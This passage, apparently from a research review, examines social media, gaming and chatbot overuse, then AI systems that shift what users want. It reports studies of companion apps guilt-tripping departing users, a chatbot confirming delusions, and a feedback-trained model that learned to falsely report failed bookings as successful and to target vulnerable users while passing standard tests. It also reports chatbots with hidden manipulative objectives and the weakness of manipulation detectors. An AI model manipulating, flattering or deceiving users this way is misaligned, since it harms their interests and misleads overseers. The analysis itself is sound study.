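Allcott and colleagues conclude from the lasting effect that social media is habit-forming. Economists call something habit-forming when using it today makes a person want it more tomorrow. For example, a woman who follows her friends' news every day may be eager to hear what happens next, but after a few weeks away she may have lost track and care less. Her use then follows her wishes both before and after the break. A habit in the learning theorists' sense would make her open the app whether or not she cared about the news.

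The limits are better evidence of conflict, because a person who expects to be happy with her own choices has little reason to restrict them in advance. Someone who sets a limit presumably expects to want more time on the app later than she now thinks is good for her, much like the investor who backs out on the day. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If that share applied to someone who spends 90 minutes a day on social media, following her long-run preferences would cut her use to about 62 minutes.

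This estimate depends on the model and on treating long-run preferences as the ones that count. It also implies that more than two-thirds of use doesn't conflict with those preferences. People who use less once they can set a limit can still act on their long-run goals, though they may need to do so before the temptation arrives.

Some of the excess use also seems to come from mistakes. People were partly unaware of their self-control problems and thought too little about how using social media now would affect their later use. According to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*, both the payments and the limits brought people's screen time closer to the amount they said was ideal. Participants also said they were less likely to lose sleep.

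*Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), attributes about a third of social media use to digital addiction. It draws on the same experiment, so it does not add a second estimate.

### Posting and sharing out of habit

The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood use "habit" in the learning-theory sense. They argue that people who frequently post on social media come to do so automatically, because a notification or the app's layout brings posting to mind.

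Anderson and Wood (2021) tested whether familiar cues trigger posting by studying a 2008 redesign of Facebook. The new design impeded posting only among frequent users, as one would expect if familiar cues had been triggering their posts. But frequent users also had the most practice with the old design, so the change could have slowed them more than others without making them want to post any less. Because the redesign changed people's surroundings but not their goals, it can't show whether their posting depended on those goals.

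Anderson and Wood (2023) later studied whether habitual posting depends on social rewards by comparing habitual users with infrequent or new ones. Likes, comments and shares had less influence on the habitual users, according to USC Dornsife, the researchers' university news site. This comes closer to testing goal sensitivity, but it assumes that people post to get likes. Someone who posts every day to keep a diary or advertise a shop might ignore likes and still stop posting as soon as the diary bored her or the shop closed.

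In *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) tried to influence people's goals when sharing news. In one of four studies, 839 people imagined seeing 16 headlines on Facebook, half of them false, and said which they would share. Half of the participants first judged whether each headline was accurate. Ceylan and colleagues reported that this reduced the spread of false news, but not among the most habitual sharers. The 15% of participants with the strongest habits accounted for 39% of the false headlines shared.

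Transparent Replications, a project that checks published psychology studies, found in its *Report #12* (2025) that the data don't support this claim, which would otherwise be some of the best evidence that a digital habit can persist against a person's goals. People who judged accuracy first shared fewer headlines and were better at sharing true ones rather than false ones. The report found no sign that this improvement depended on how strong their habits were (p = 0.72).

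Ceylan and colleagues took this lack of a difference as evidence that the question had not helped habitual sharers. It could equally mean that the question helped everyone. If thinking about accuracy halved everybody's odds of sharing a false story, a habitual sharer who would have shared half of the false stories would share a third, and an occasional sharer who would have shared a fifth would share a ninth. The habitual sharer would still spread more false news, but the question would have reduced both people's odds by the same proportion.

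Transparent Replications also found that one of the four questions about sharing habits mistakenly asked about reading news, that the study was probably too small to detect a difference between habitual and other sharers, and that the "weak habit" group consisted of people with scores below the lowest possible score. Ceylan and colleagues told Transparent Replications that they disagree about how serious these problems are and that their results hold without the misworded question. They also said that both strong and weak habitual users had reduced their sharing slightly, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that habitual users don't respond.

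Even a flawless version of this study would be a weak test of goal sensitivity. Asking people whether a headline is accurate reminds them about truth, but it may not make them care about it. Someone who shares a false story because it is funny can recognize that it is false and share it anyway. The participants also only said what they would do, and habits are supposed to operate when people aren't thinking about their choices.

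### Video games

Problem gaming has more formal recognition as a diagnosis than problem social media use. The current International Classification of Diseases includes gaming disorder, defined by impaired control over gaming, giving gaming priority over other activities, and continuing despite harm, usually for a year. Continuing despite harm resembles compulsion in drug research.

Two studies published in 2025 used laboratory tasks to compare goal-directed and habitual control in gaming disorder. In *Imbalanced goal-directed and habitual control in individuals with internet gaming disorder*, Lei, Huang and colleagues (2025) scanned people's brains and found that an imbalance between the two kinds of control was associated with more severe symptoms. They suggest that a tendency towards habit could help cause or maintain the disorder. But years of heavy gaming could also change how people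 make decisions, or something else, such as stress, could affect both the imbalance and the symptoms.

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Increasingly dependent on habit?*, recorded electrical activity in the brain during a task like the slips-of-action test that Ersche and colleagues gave to cocaine users. The task removes the value of an outcome in the laboratory, but not the value of the game that the person plays at home. A person could keep responding for worthless outcomes in the laboratory and still drop a favourite game when friends moved to another one.

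### People who describe themselves as addicted to chatbots

Research on chatbots is newer and depends even more on what users say about themselves. For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 794 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums, written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025. In 334 of them, the writer described their own addictive use.

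Shen and colleagues identified three types. The largest, with 125 entries, was escapist roleplay, in which people became absorbed in stories and characters they created with a chatbot. One user described neglecting schoolwork to spend whole days on these stories. In another 86 entries, people had become attached to a chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist. In 13 more, people were drawn into pursuing questions and ideas, which Shen and colleagues call epistemic rabbit holes. The remaining entries didn't clearly fit a type.

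Shen and colleagues say that in all the types, a chatbot gives people exactly what they ask for with almost no effort. Shen and colleagues call this the "AI Genie" phenomenon. For example, a person who likes a television character can talk to him at any hour, in any plot, and start again if the story disappoints.

Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described the chatbot as dominating the person's thoughts or behaviour, 32% a conflict with other parts of life, and 23% a failure to cut down. Some people also reported distress when they couldn't use the chatbot. These symptoms are among the standard components of behavioural addiction, but Shen and colleagues sorted the entries using categories taken from earlier addiction research, so finding these symptoms doesn't independently confirm that the posts describe an addiction.

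Shen and colleagues found the posts by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "dependence", then kept those in which people said they had the problem. This sample would rarely include someone who happily used a chatbot for five hours a day, or someone who had given it up easily. The study can therefore describe what some distressed users experience, but it can't show how common they are or whether heavy use usually leads to distress.

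One user repeatedly deleted and reinstalled the app, and said that chatting was the only thing that relieved his stress. He sounds like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but his behavior also fits Hogarth's account of addiction, because a person who badly wants relief and knows where to get it is acting on a goal. His post doesn't show whether he would leave the app deleted if his stress went away, or still find himself opening it.

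Shen and colleagues also found that the recovery strategies people considered helpful differed between the types. For example, finding a substitute activity may work better for people absorbed in roleplay. This is a useful lead for treatment, though people who post about a strategy may not be typical of those who try it.

### A month of daily conversations

A randomised trial can avoid some of these problems. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

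None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. An expressive voice didn't detectably make people more dependent than plain text, nor did a month of talking about personal rather than impersonal matters. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all the outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

The second finding is weaker evidence than the first because nobody was assigned to heavy use. Chatting for longer may have made some people lonelier, but they may also have chatted for longer because they were already lonely. The null result is limited too, because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT. The trial can compare kinds of use, but it can't show how a month with a chatbot differs from a month without one.

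The people in the analysis were also unusually persistent. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report that 2,539 people enrolled. They excluded 644 for missing daily tasks, another 101 for using the chatbot too little, and others for different reasons. People who found it easy to leave the chatbot alone were therefore less likely to be in the final sample.

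Shi and colleagues looked at a different outcome in the same trial. Before and after the four weeks, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. They could choose both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
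| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The assigned topic did make a difference here. The groups started from different levels, but the effect of personal topics remained when Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers. In the policy paper *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) use this result to argue that ordinary chatbot use can gradually redirect people from human support to AI.

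The title overstates the trial's results. Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence directly and found that the assigned topic had no significant effect on it. People's answers about whom they would talk to did change, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't observe whom people then turned to. Even in the group with personal topics, far more people chose a human than an AI.

People may also have changed their answers because they learned something. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people spend five minutes telling either an AI or a human stranger about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70% of those who talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who talked to a stranger. Those who talked to the AI also found it more supportive than they had expected. Similarly, a diner who returns to a new restaurant because he liked it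 has changed his choice, but that choice still depends on what he wants to eat.

### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

A user who types "goodbye" to a chatbot has just stated a goal, so what they do in the next few minutes can show whether their choices still follow it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond to that goodbye. These apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, offer friendship, romance or emotional support.

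Users said goodbye in between 12% and 23% of conversations across three sets of chatbot conversations, and were more likely to do so after longer ones. De Freitas and colleagues then examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o, a language model, play the user for four exchanges and then say goodbye. The companion responded with an emotional appeal 37% of the time. Some companions tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others mentioned a selfie the user might want to see before going.

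De Freitas and colleagues also tested the appeals on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The appeals increased engagement after people said goodbye, such as the number of messages they wrote, by up to 14 times. People seemed to stay out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

These experiments are among the few in this field that change something and measure the effect on behaviour. But a person who has said goodbye usually has little more to write, so a few extra messages can be a large percentage increase. The experiments also count someone as more engaged whether she stays to see the selfie, and so is acting on a new goal, or writes back angrily that she has to go, and so is still pursuing her original goal of leaving.

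Many companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, all of which benefit from longer use, so the companies have a motive to keep users from leaving. An appeal that delays a user for that reason would give the company a small amount of outside control over when she leaves. But frequent appeals don't show that anyone designed them for this purpose, since a chatbot trained on human conversations might protest at a goodbye because people do. To tell the difference, one would need to know whether the appeals change when the company's interests do.

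The appeals that prolong a conversation may also cause companies to lose users later. In another experiment, they made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive.

Users can also see appeals to stay when they try to leave for good. Shen and colleagues quote the warning Character.AI showed people deleting their accounts, which said they would lose "the love that we shared". That may be the worst time to show such a message to someone who has already deleted and reinstalled the app several times.

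### Whether to call it addiction

Anderson and Wood doubt that most heavy social media users are addicted. They surveyed 1,204 American adults and found that Instagram users may overestimate how addicted they are, as described in Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*. They attribute most excessive use to habit, and reserve "addiction" for a cluster of symptoms such as craving, withdrawal and continued use despite harm.

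This contrast between habit and addiction seems to conflict with Everitt and Robbins's theory, in which drug addiction is largely habit. It makes sense if Anderson and Wood mean that someone can open Instagram forty times a day without craving it, suffering when she can't use it, or being harmed much by it. Calling her an addict might then convince her that she can't change, when moving the app off her home screen could be enough to break the habit.

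Shen and colleagues report that critics of the term "chatbot addiction" see too little evidence that people suffer serious consequences or can no longer function. Shen and colleagues agree that researchers shouldn't turn everyday behaviour into an illness, but answer that failing to recognise real problems also harms people. In some of the posts they studied, people describe neglecting schoolwork and relationships. A few hundred such accounts justify taking the problem seriously but don't establish a disorder.

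Part of the dispute is about what "addiction" means. Allcott and colleagues say that digital addiction drives a third of social media use, meaning that people would not spend that time if they followed their long-run preferences. Anderson and Wood use the word for clinical symptoms. If a woman spends 90 minutes a day on Instagram, wishes she spent 60, and has no other complaint, her extra 30 minutes would count toward Allcott and colleagues' third, but she would not be addicted in Anderson and Wood's sense.

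Neither use of the word settles whether someone's choices still depend on her goals.

### What questionnaires leave out

Imagine two men who both think about their chatbot companion all day, have tried to cut down and failed, and are losing sleep. One talks to it because he is lonely in the evenings, and would stop if an old friend moved in. The other would keep opening the app even with the friend sitting next to him. A questionnaire that measures conflict and distress would give both men the same score. The difference between them appears only when their need for company changes.

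In research on general-purpose chatbots, the closest thing to such a change is an experiment in which researchers paid people to stop using them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They asked 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks, for a bonus of $80, and the others to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers also checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

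Of the 263 people in the two-week group who finished the study, 214 abstained throughout. Even if everyone who dropped out used AI, 70% of the original group abstained. Most of these daily users could go without AI for two weeks when paid about $6 a day, with some help from the blocking. The two-week group also became slightly less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person, and their working hours did not change significantly.

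The high rate of abstinence is weak evidence about people who feel addicted. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out anyone who found the idea unbearable. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and someone who uses it to write emails can write them without it. The browser blocking also makes the result harder to interpret, because it gave participants less opportunity to show whether they would resist using AI.

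The follow-up results are a reason to be cautious about self-reports. Two weeks after the experiment, people who had abstained for longer reported spending much less time with AI than the others did (p < 0.001). But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in time spent (p = 0.80) or messages sent (p = 0.86). The smaller sample may have hidden a real difference. Two weeks without ChatGPT may also have changed how people thought about their use more than it changed their use.

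People who feel attached to a chatbot sometimes stop using it without being paid to. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439, about a quarter, no longer used chatbots at all. Nobody knows what happened to the 743 who didn't reply. The result resembles Heyman's surveys, in which most people who had been addicted to drugs eventually quit. But some of the 108 may have got bored without ever having been attached to a chatbot.

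## AI systems that change what their users want

Most of the daily ChatGPT users in Zhao and colleagues' experiment went two weeks without AI. But someone who could easily give up a chatbot may still let it decide what she does while using it, or come to want different things because of it. Preference capture is a lasting change in a person's choices or goals that serves an AI system's objective and that the person would not endorse. There are two kinds, and a test of goal sensitivity can detect only one.

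Suppose a woman spends most evenings talking to a companion app that earns more the longer she talks. In the first kind of capture, her goals stay the same but her choices stop following them. She still wants to see her friends on Fridays, but the app talks her into staying at home, and it would keep her there just as reliably if she wanted to go to the gym or visit her mother. In the second kind, her goals change and her choices follow the new ones. After some months she would rather talk to the app than see her friends, so she stays at home, but she would go out if she began to miss them.

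In the first case, an experimenter who varied the user's goals would notice the problem, because the user would stay at home whatever she wanted. In the second case, her choices would seem healthy, like those of the businessman with the drugged coffee, unless the experimenter also knew what she had wanted before she started using the app.

### Choices handed over to a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for something like the first kind in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. A language model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A larger model then rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for three kinds of distortion.

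Reality distortion affects what a user believes. For example, some users said that relatives or government agents were stalking them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In value judgement distortion, users let Claude decide what is right or important. Some asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude called their partners toxic or told the users to leave them. In action distortion, users let Claude decide what to do in matters that depend on their values. For example, Claude wrote complete romantic messages for them, with instructions on when to send them.

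A conversation rarely shows what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for these distortions. They compare this potential to that of a doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what he knows about his illness. She could disempower him, but does so only if she acts against what he considers his interests. To find actual cases, they looked for signs such as a user regretting something he had done on Claude's advice, or acting on a false belief. Anthropic's summary of the study also gives the rates for milder cases.

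| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Signs of actual distortion appeared in roughly one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and in about one in fifty with the same level of potential for action distortion. The true shares are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude.

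About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The severe rates are rough estimates. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human raters' ratings. But moderate reality distortion is about five times as common as severe, so mistaking a tenth of the moderate cases for severe ones would inflate the severe figure by about half. Even so, at the estimated rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe reality distortion.

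### Messages that users regretted

In one group of about 50 cases, Claude wrote messages or coached users through writing them, and the users sent them to people they were dating, relatives and former partners. Many later told Claude they regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some described arguments, rejection or being blocked.

Nobody forced these users to press send, but *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a study of how people delegate to chatbots, points out that having the final say over an AI-written text doesn't by itself give a person control over what the text does. Someone who wants to make peace with her sister and trusts a chatbot's view of what will work may approve a message that starts a fight.

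Her regret shows that the message didn't serve her goals, but it doesn't show that her choice was insensitive to them. If she had wanted to end the relationship, she might have asked for a different message and got one. In that case her choice did depend on her goal, and she was misinformed, like the chooser with the swapped labels. If Claude would have written much the same confrontational message whatever she wanted, her choice no longer depended on her goal. A transcript can't tell these cases apart because it shows only what she did with the goal she had.

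Another group of about 50 users came to believe in conspiracies and other false ideas. Some ended relationships or sent angry messages as a result. Most of them expressed no regret, because they still believed what Claude had confirmed.

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs.

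This doesn't prove that people prefer answers that take decisions away from them. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer to the same question. People who ask Claude to judge their marriage may also be more grateful for any reply than people who ask it to fix a spreadsheet, although Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each topic.

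The study is weaker evidence of capture than of bad advice. It covers single conversations, so it can't show a lasting change, and it doesn't establish that the advice served any objective of Claude's. Its main gap, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, is that they usually couldn't observe what users valued. A woman who leaves her husband after Claude calls him abusive may have given up her own judgement, or she may have wanted to leave for years.

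### Deferring by choice

The users in these conversations mostly asked for what they got. They wrote "what should I do?" or "write this for me", and Anthropic concludes that they gave up control voluntarily and that Claude went along with it. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't a problem in itself, and suggest that the high approval ratings could reflect a real desire to defer.

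A man who hates planning meals might tell a chatbot that he is vegetarian and has £40 a week, then cook whatever it suggests. He makes almost none of the decisions himself, but his dinners still depend on his goals if the chatbot changes the menu when he starts eating fish. The arrangement would go wrong if the chatbot began to favour a supermarket that paid its maker, or if he stopped noticing that the meals no longer suited him. Testing whether he has lost control would require changing his instructions and checking whether the menu changes to match, rather than counting how many decisions he makes.

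*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) rated about 250,000 conversations on a scale from the AI acting alone to the human in complete control. The human led and the AI assisted in 72% of them. In 18.2%, the AI did the work with little or no human input, most often in tasks such as making slides, where mistakes are easy to correct.

These figures are evidence that chatbot users don't generally hand over their decisions. But a person can lead a conversation and still make choices that don't serve his goals. Many of the users whose false beliefs Claude confirmed were also leading the conversation. They brought the theory, asked Claude to confirm it and built on the answer.

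### How a system can gain by changing its users

A system can change what people want without anyone designing it to. Suppose a company trains a recommender, the program that decides which posts or videos a person sees next, to get as many clicks as possible over a month. A user's clicks depend on her tastes, which depend partly on what the recommender has shown her. Some tastes produce more clicks than others, perhaps because there is more content to match them or because people who have them click more predictably. If the recommender happens to push users towards those tastes, training will strengthen that behaviour because it leads to more clicks.

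Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an example with numbers. Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories and dislikes seeing them, so the first one a system shows him earns −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at +100. If the system shows him one a day, its total after n days is

−100 + 100 × (n − 1).

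That is −100 after one day, 0 after two, 100 after three and 2,800 after thirty. If leaving Bob alone earns 0, a system that counts only today's reward will leave him alone, while one that plans three or more days ahead will convert him. Once converted, Bob asks for conspiracy theories and is pleased to get them. His original self would have been horrified, but that no longer affects the system's reward.

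One possible fix is to score everything by Bob's original preferences. A system that did so would leave the original Bob alone, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would pull him back whenever he began to have doubts. It could also make someone miserable by serving an old ambition. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served only his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it.

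Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes people trust the system less later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which version of a person a system should serve, and find a flaw in each. Some reward the system for unwanted influence. Others are so cautious that the system often has to do nothing. One of these allows an action only if every possible version of the person would be at least as well off as without the system.

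They also point out that the same numbers can describe good influence. Suppose Bob hates running, and a coach gets him to run every morning until he loves it. His first run is worth −100 to him and each later one +100. Few people would call this manipulation. Deciding whether the change was good requires either a judgement about whether to trust Bob's preferences from before or after it, or a baseline for how he would have changed without the coach.

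### Simulated users

The problem is older than chatbots. One example is Kenton and colleagues' recommender, which might push people towards extreme views. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a recommender to see whether it would act on an incentive to change its users' tastes. At each of ten steps, it showed simulated users a selection of items, and they tended to choose the ones closest to their tastes. Their tastes then shifted towards ones that the selection they expected would satisfy more easily. The simulation also made users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

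| What the recommender was trained for | Engagement, judged by users' tastes at the time | The same choices, judged by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but its users' choices came to have slightly negative value by the standards they started with. Penalizing the recommender for shifting users' tastes reversed this loss of value but reduced engagement.

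These users chose according to their tastes at every step, and did so more consistently than before in the regions that attracted the recommender. They could therefore score higher on a test of goal sensitivity after the system had changed their tastes.

The simulation shows that such a system can learn to manipulate its users, but it doesn't show how often real systems do. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation was advantageous, and they say that not every real setting will be like that. Real people also have beliefs and long-term plans that the simulated users lacked.

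Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, asked whether language models would learn something similar from approval. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by language models.

In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs up if it encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers removed from the training data the conversations that a second model judged harmful, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of the trip.

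The users' goals do not change in either setting. The therapy users already wanted the drugs, and the chatbot served that wish instead of what they might have endorsed on reflection. The traveller wanted a ticket throughout but was mistaken about whether he had one.

A third setting comes closer to the second kind of capture. Simulated users weren't sure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who tried it had a good experience and then rated the chatbot higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic because they wrote the rule that trying the harmful thing would put users in a better mood.

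In the paper's most worrying result, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave it only to them, while giving everybody else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the difference. A study that looked only at the average user could miss it too.

Companies don't usually train chatbots on thumbs-up ratings alone. Many use a preference model, which learns from people's ratings to score possible answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one with 360 invented prompts that invited Claude to take over a decision. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each prompt didn't much change the share of answers that took over the decision. This result is milder than Williams and colleagues' results, but it means this preference model didn't reliably discourage such answers.

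### Experiments with real people

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, ran an experiment called Puppet at MIT and Carnegie Mellon. Their 1,035 participants in the United States and Britain picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. For some participants, the chatbot had a hidden harmful incentive, such as to sell them something or make them dependent on it. For others, it had a hidden incentive to help them or no hidden incentive. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk.

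Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, but this figure counts movement in either direction and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden incentive, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds of moving towards the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01). If 30% of people would otherwise have moved that way, doubling the odds would raise the figure to about 46%. The chatbots with helpful incentives may have pulled people the other way, which could account for part of the difference.

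A man who leaves the conversation believing that risky investments usually pay off may buy more of them, but he still wants money, as he did before. His choice serves the hidden incentive because of a false belief, which good information might correct. Nobody checked whether participants acted on their new beliefs or still held them a week later. The experiment is evidence that a chatbot can lead people into mistakes that benefit someone else, which is a possible route to the first kind of capture, but it doesn't show that their values changed.

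Puppet also casts doubt on scanning conversations for manipulative language as a safeguard. It tested four published methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasiveness. Only one of the resulting scores, a rating of overall persuasiveness, was related to how much people's beliefs had shifted, and the correlation was just 0.14.

Other experiments come closer to measuring choices. In one by Sabour and colleagues (2025), described by Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, chatbots with hidden objectives moved people towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. Chatbots given only a hidden objective were nearly as effective as those also given psychological tactics. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats hidden objectives as the defining feature of AI manipulation. By that definition, a chatbot is manipulative if it recommends an expensive phone because of a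 secret commission, but not if it openly argues for buying the phone.

Flattery may affect people's motives more directly. Sharma and colleagues describe a study by Cheng and colleagues (2025) in which people who discussed real conflicts with a flattering AI became less willing to repair the relationship. This would be a change of goal if they had come to care less about the other person, but not if they still cared and had become surer that the other person was to blame.

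The best sign of changed wants in real users probably comes from Shi and colleagues, who found that people's stated choices shifted from humans towards AI after a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT. That shift may only reflect what people had learned about the chatbot. Researchers in these experiments never measured people's values before and after letting an AI system pursue its own objective for months. The second kind of capture is well established in simulated users but largely untested in real ones.

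### People who say AI gives them more control

Many people who use chatbots every day report the opposite of capture. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The users recorded video diaries, and researchers interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of being able to shape their own lives.

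A parent in Singapore, whom the study calls Koh, used a chatbot to learn enough about autism to judge the specialists treating their son. A flight attendant in Germany used one to make music and become a DJ. Such people could act on goals they had previously lacked the knowledge or skill to pursue, so AI may have made their choices more sensitive to their goals.

The participants also kept using chatbots after serious failures. Rhonda, a business owner, asked one to prepare a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done. Ten hours before the meeting, it had produced nothing. She kept using it. She credited AI with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult, and she thought this outweighed one bad night, although her continued use could look like persistence despite harm.

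Beacock and colleagues say that some of these perceived gains may be illusory. Their sample was small, they recruited only people who already used chatbots daily, and Google, which sells a chatbot, funded the work and employed several of the researchers. The participants were sometimes critical, though. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, caught himself wanting to ask it for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". Lila kept asking a chatbot to revise her work emails because she assumed its version would be better than her own.

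The hardest case to judge is Angela, who had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends. She called her chatbot her adviser and big sister, and said it now did what her best friend used to do. She credited it with helping her reverse prediabetes, leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Sharma and colleagues' method might have flagged her conversations for attachment and for letting an AI judge the people in her life, but she saw herself as taking charge.

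Angela may well be right. Her approval is some evidence, since the people who regretted their messages withdrew their approval. But Bob would also approve of the system that turned him into a conspiracy theorist, so a user's satisfaction after a change can't by itself show that she would have endorsed the change beforehand.

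## How goal sensitivity could be tested in people who use AI

We could learn more from an experiment than from users' satisfaction. The experiment would vary what people want, what they believe, whether they have the AI, and what the AI is trying to achieve. Researchers have varied most of these, but usually in separate studies.

Researchers could test the companion app that profits from long conversations by studying users' choice between staying at home on Friday evening and going out with friends.

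### Recording goals first

The researchers would ask people what they want from their Friday evenings before anyone installs the app. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, took a similar first step in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the health experiments, participants rated their preference between two invented supplements on a scale from 0 to 100. One might help them sleep quickly but leave them groggy, while the other worked slowly with less risk. Some participants then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model instructed to favour one supplement, and others read cards that favoured one. Afterwards, everyone rated the supplements again.

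Ratings record only the goals people state. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found that people convey their preferences to an AI better by making choices than by writing prompts. The AI could predict people's preferences from as few as two choices as well as it could from a prompt, and people often misjudged which method was more accurate. The researchers should therefore also record some real choices. These would have to date from before people started using the app, because if the researchers inferred goals from the same choices they were testing, the goals and choices would always match.

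*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) surveyed people's preferences and then kept a summary on the screen while a human or an AI tried to persuade them. A study of capture should leave out such reminders, since they might protect people from influence that would work on them outside the study.

### Changing goals and correcting beliefs

People who want to go out may differ in many ways from people who want to stay in, so researchers need to assign the goals at random. They could offer half the participants a bonus for staying in on Friday to finish a short book, and the other half the same bonus for meeting friends. They would then check that each person wants the bonus and knows how to earn it. Otherwise, someone who didn't care about the bonus would seem to have lost control, which is the same problem as failed devaluation.

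Bonuses may make people think more carefully, so an app that has little influence over their choices on a Friday with a bonus might have much more on an ordinary Friday.

The next step is to correct false beliefs, as in the planet game. If the app has told a user that her friends are tired of her, the researchers could show her that they aren't and see whether she goes out.

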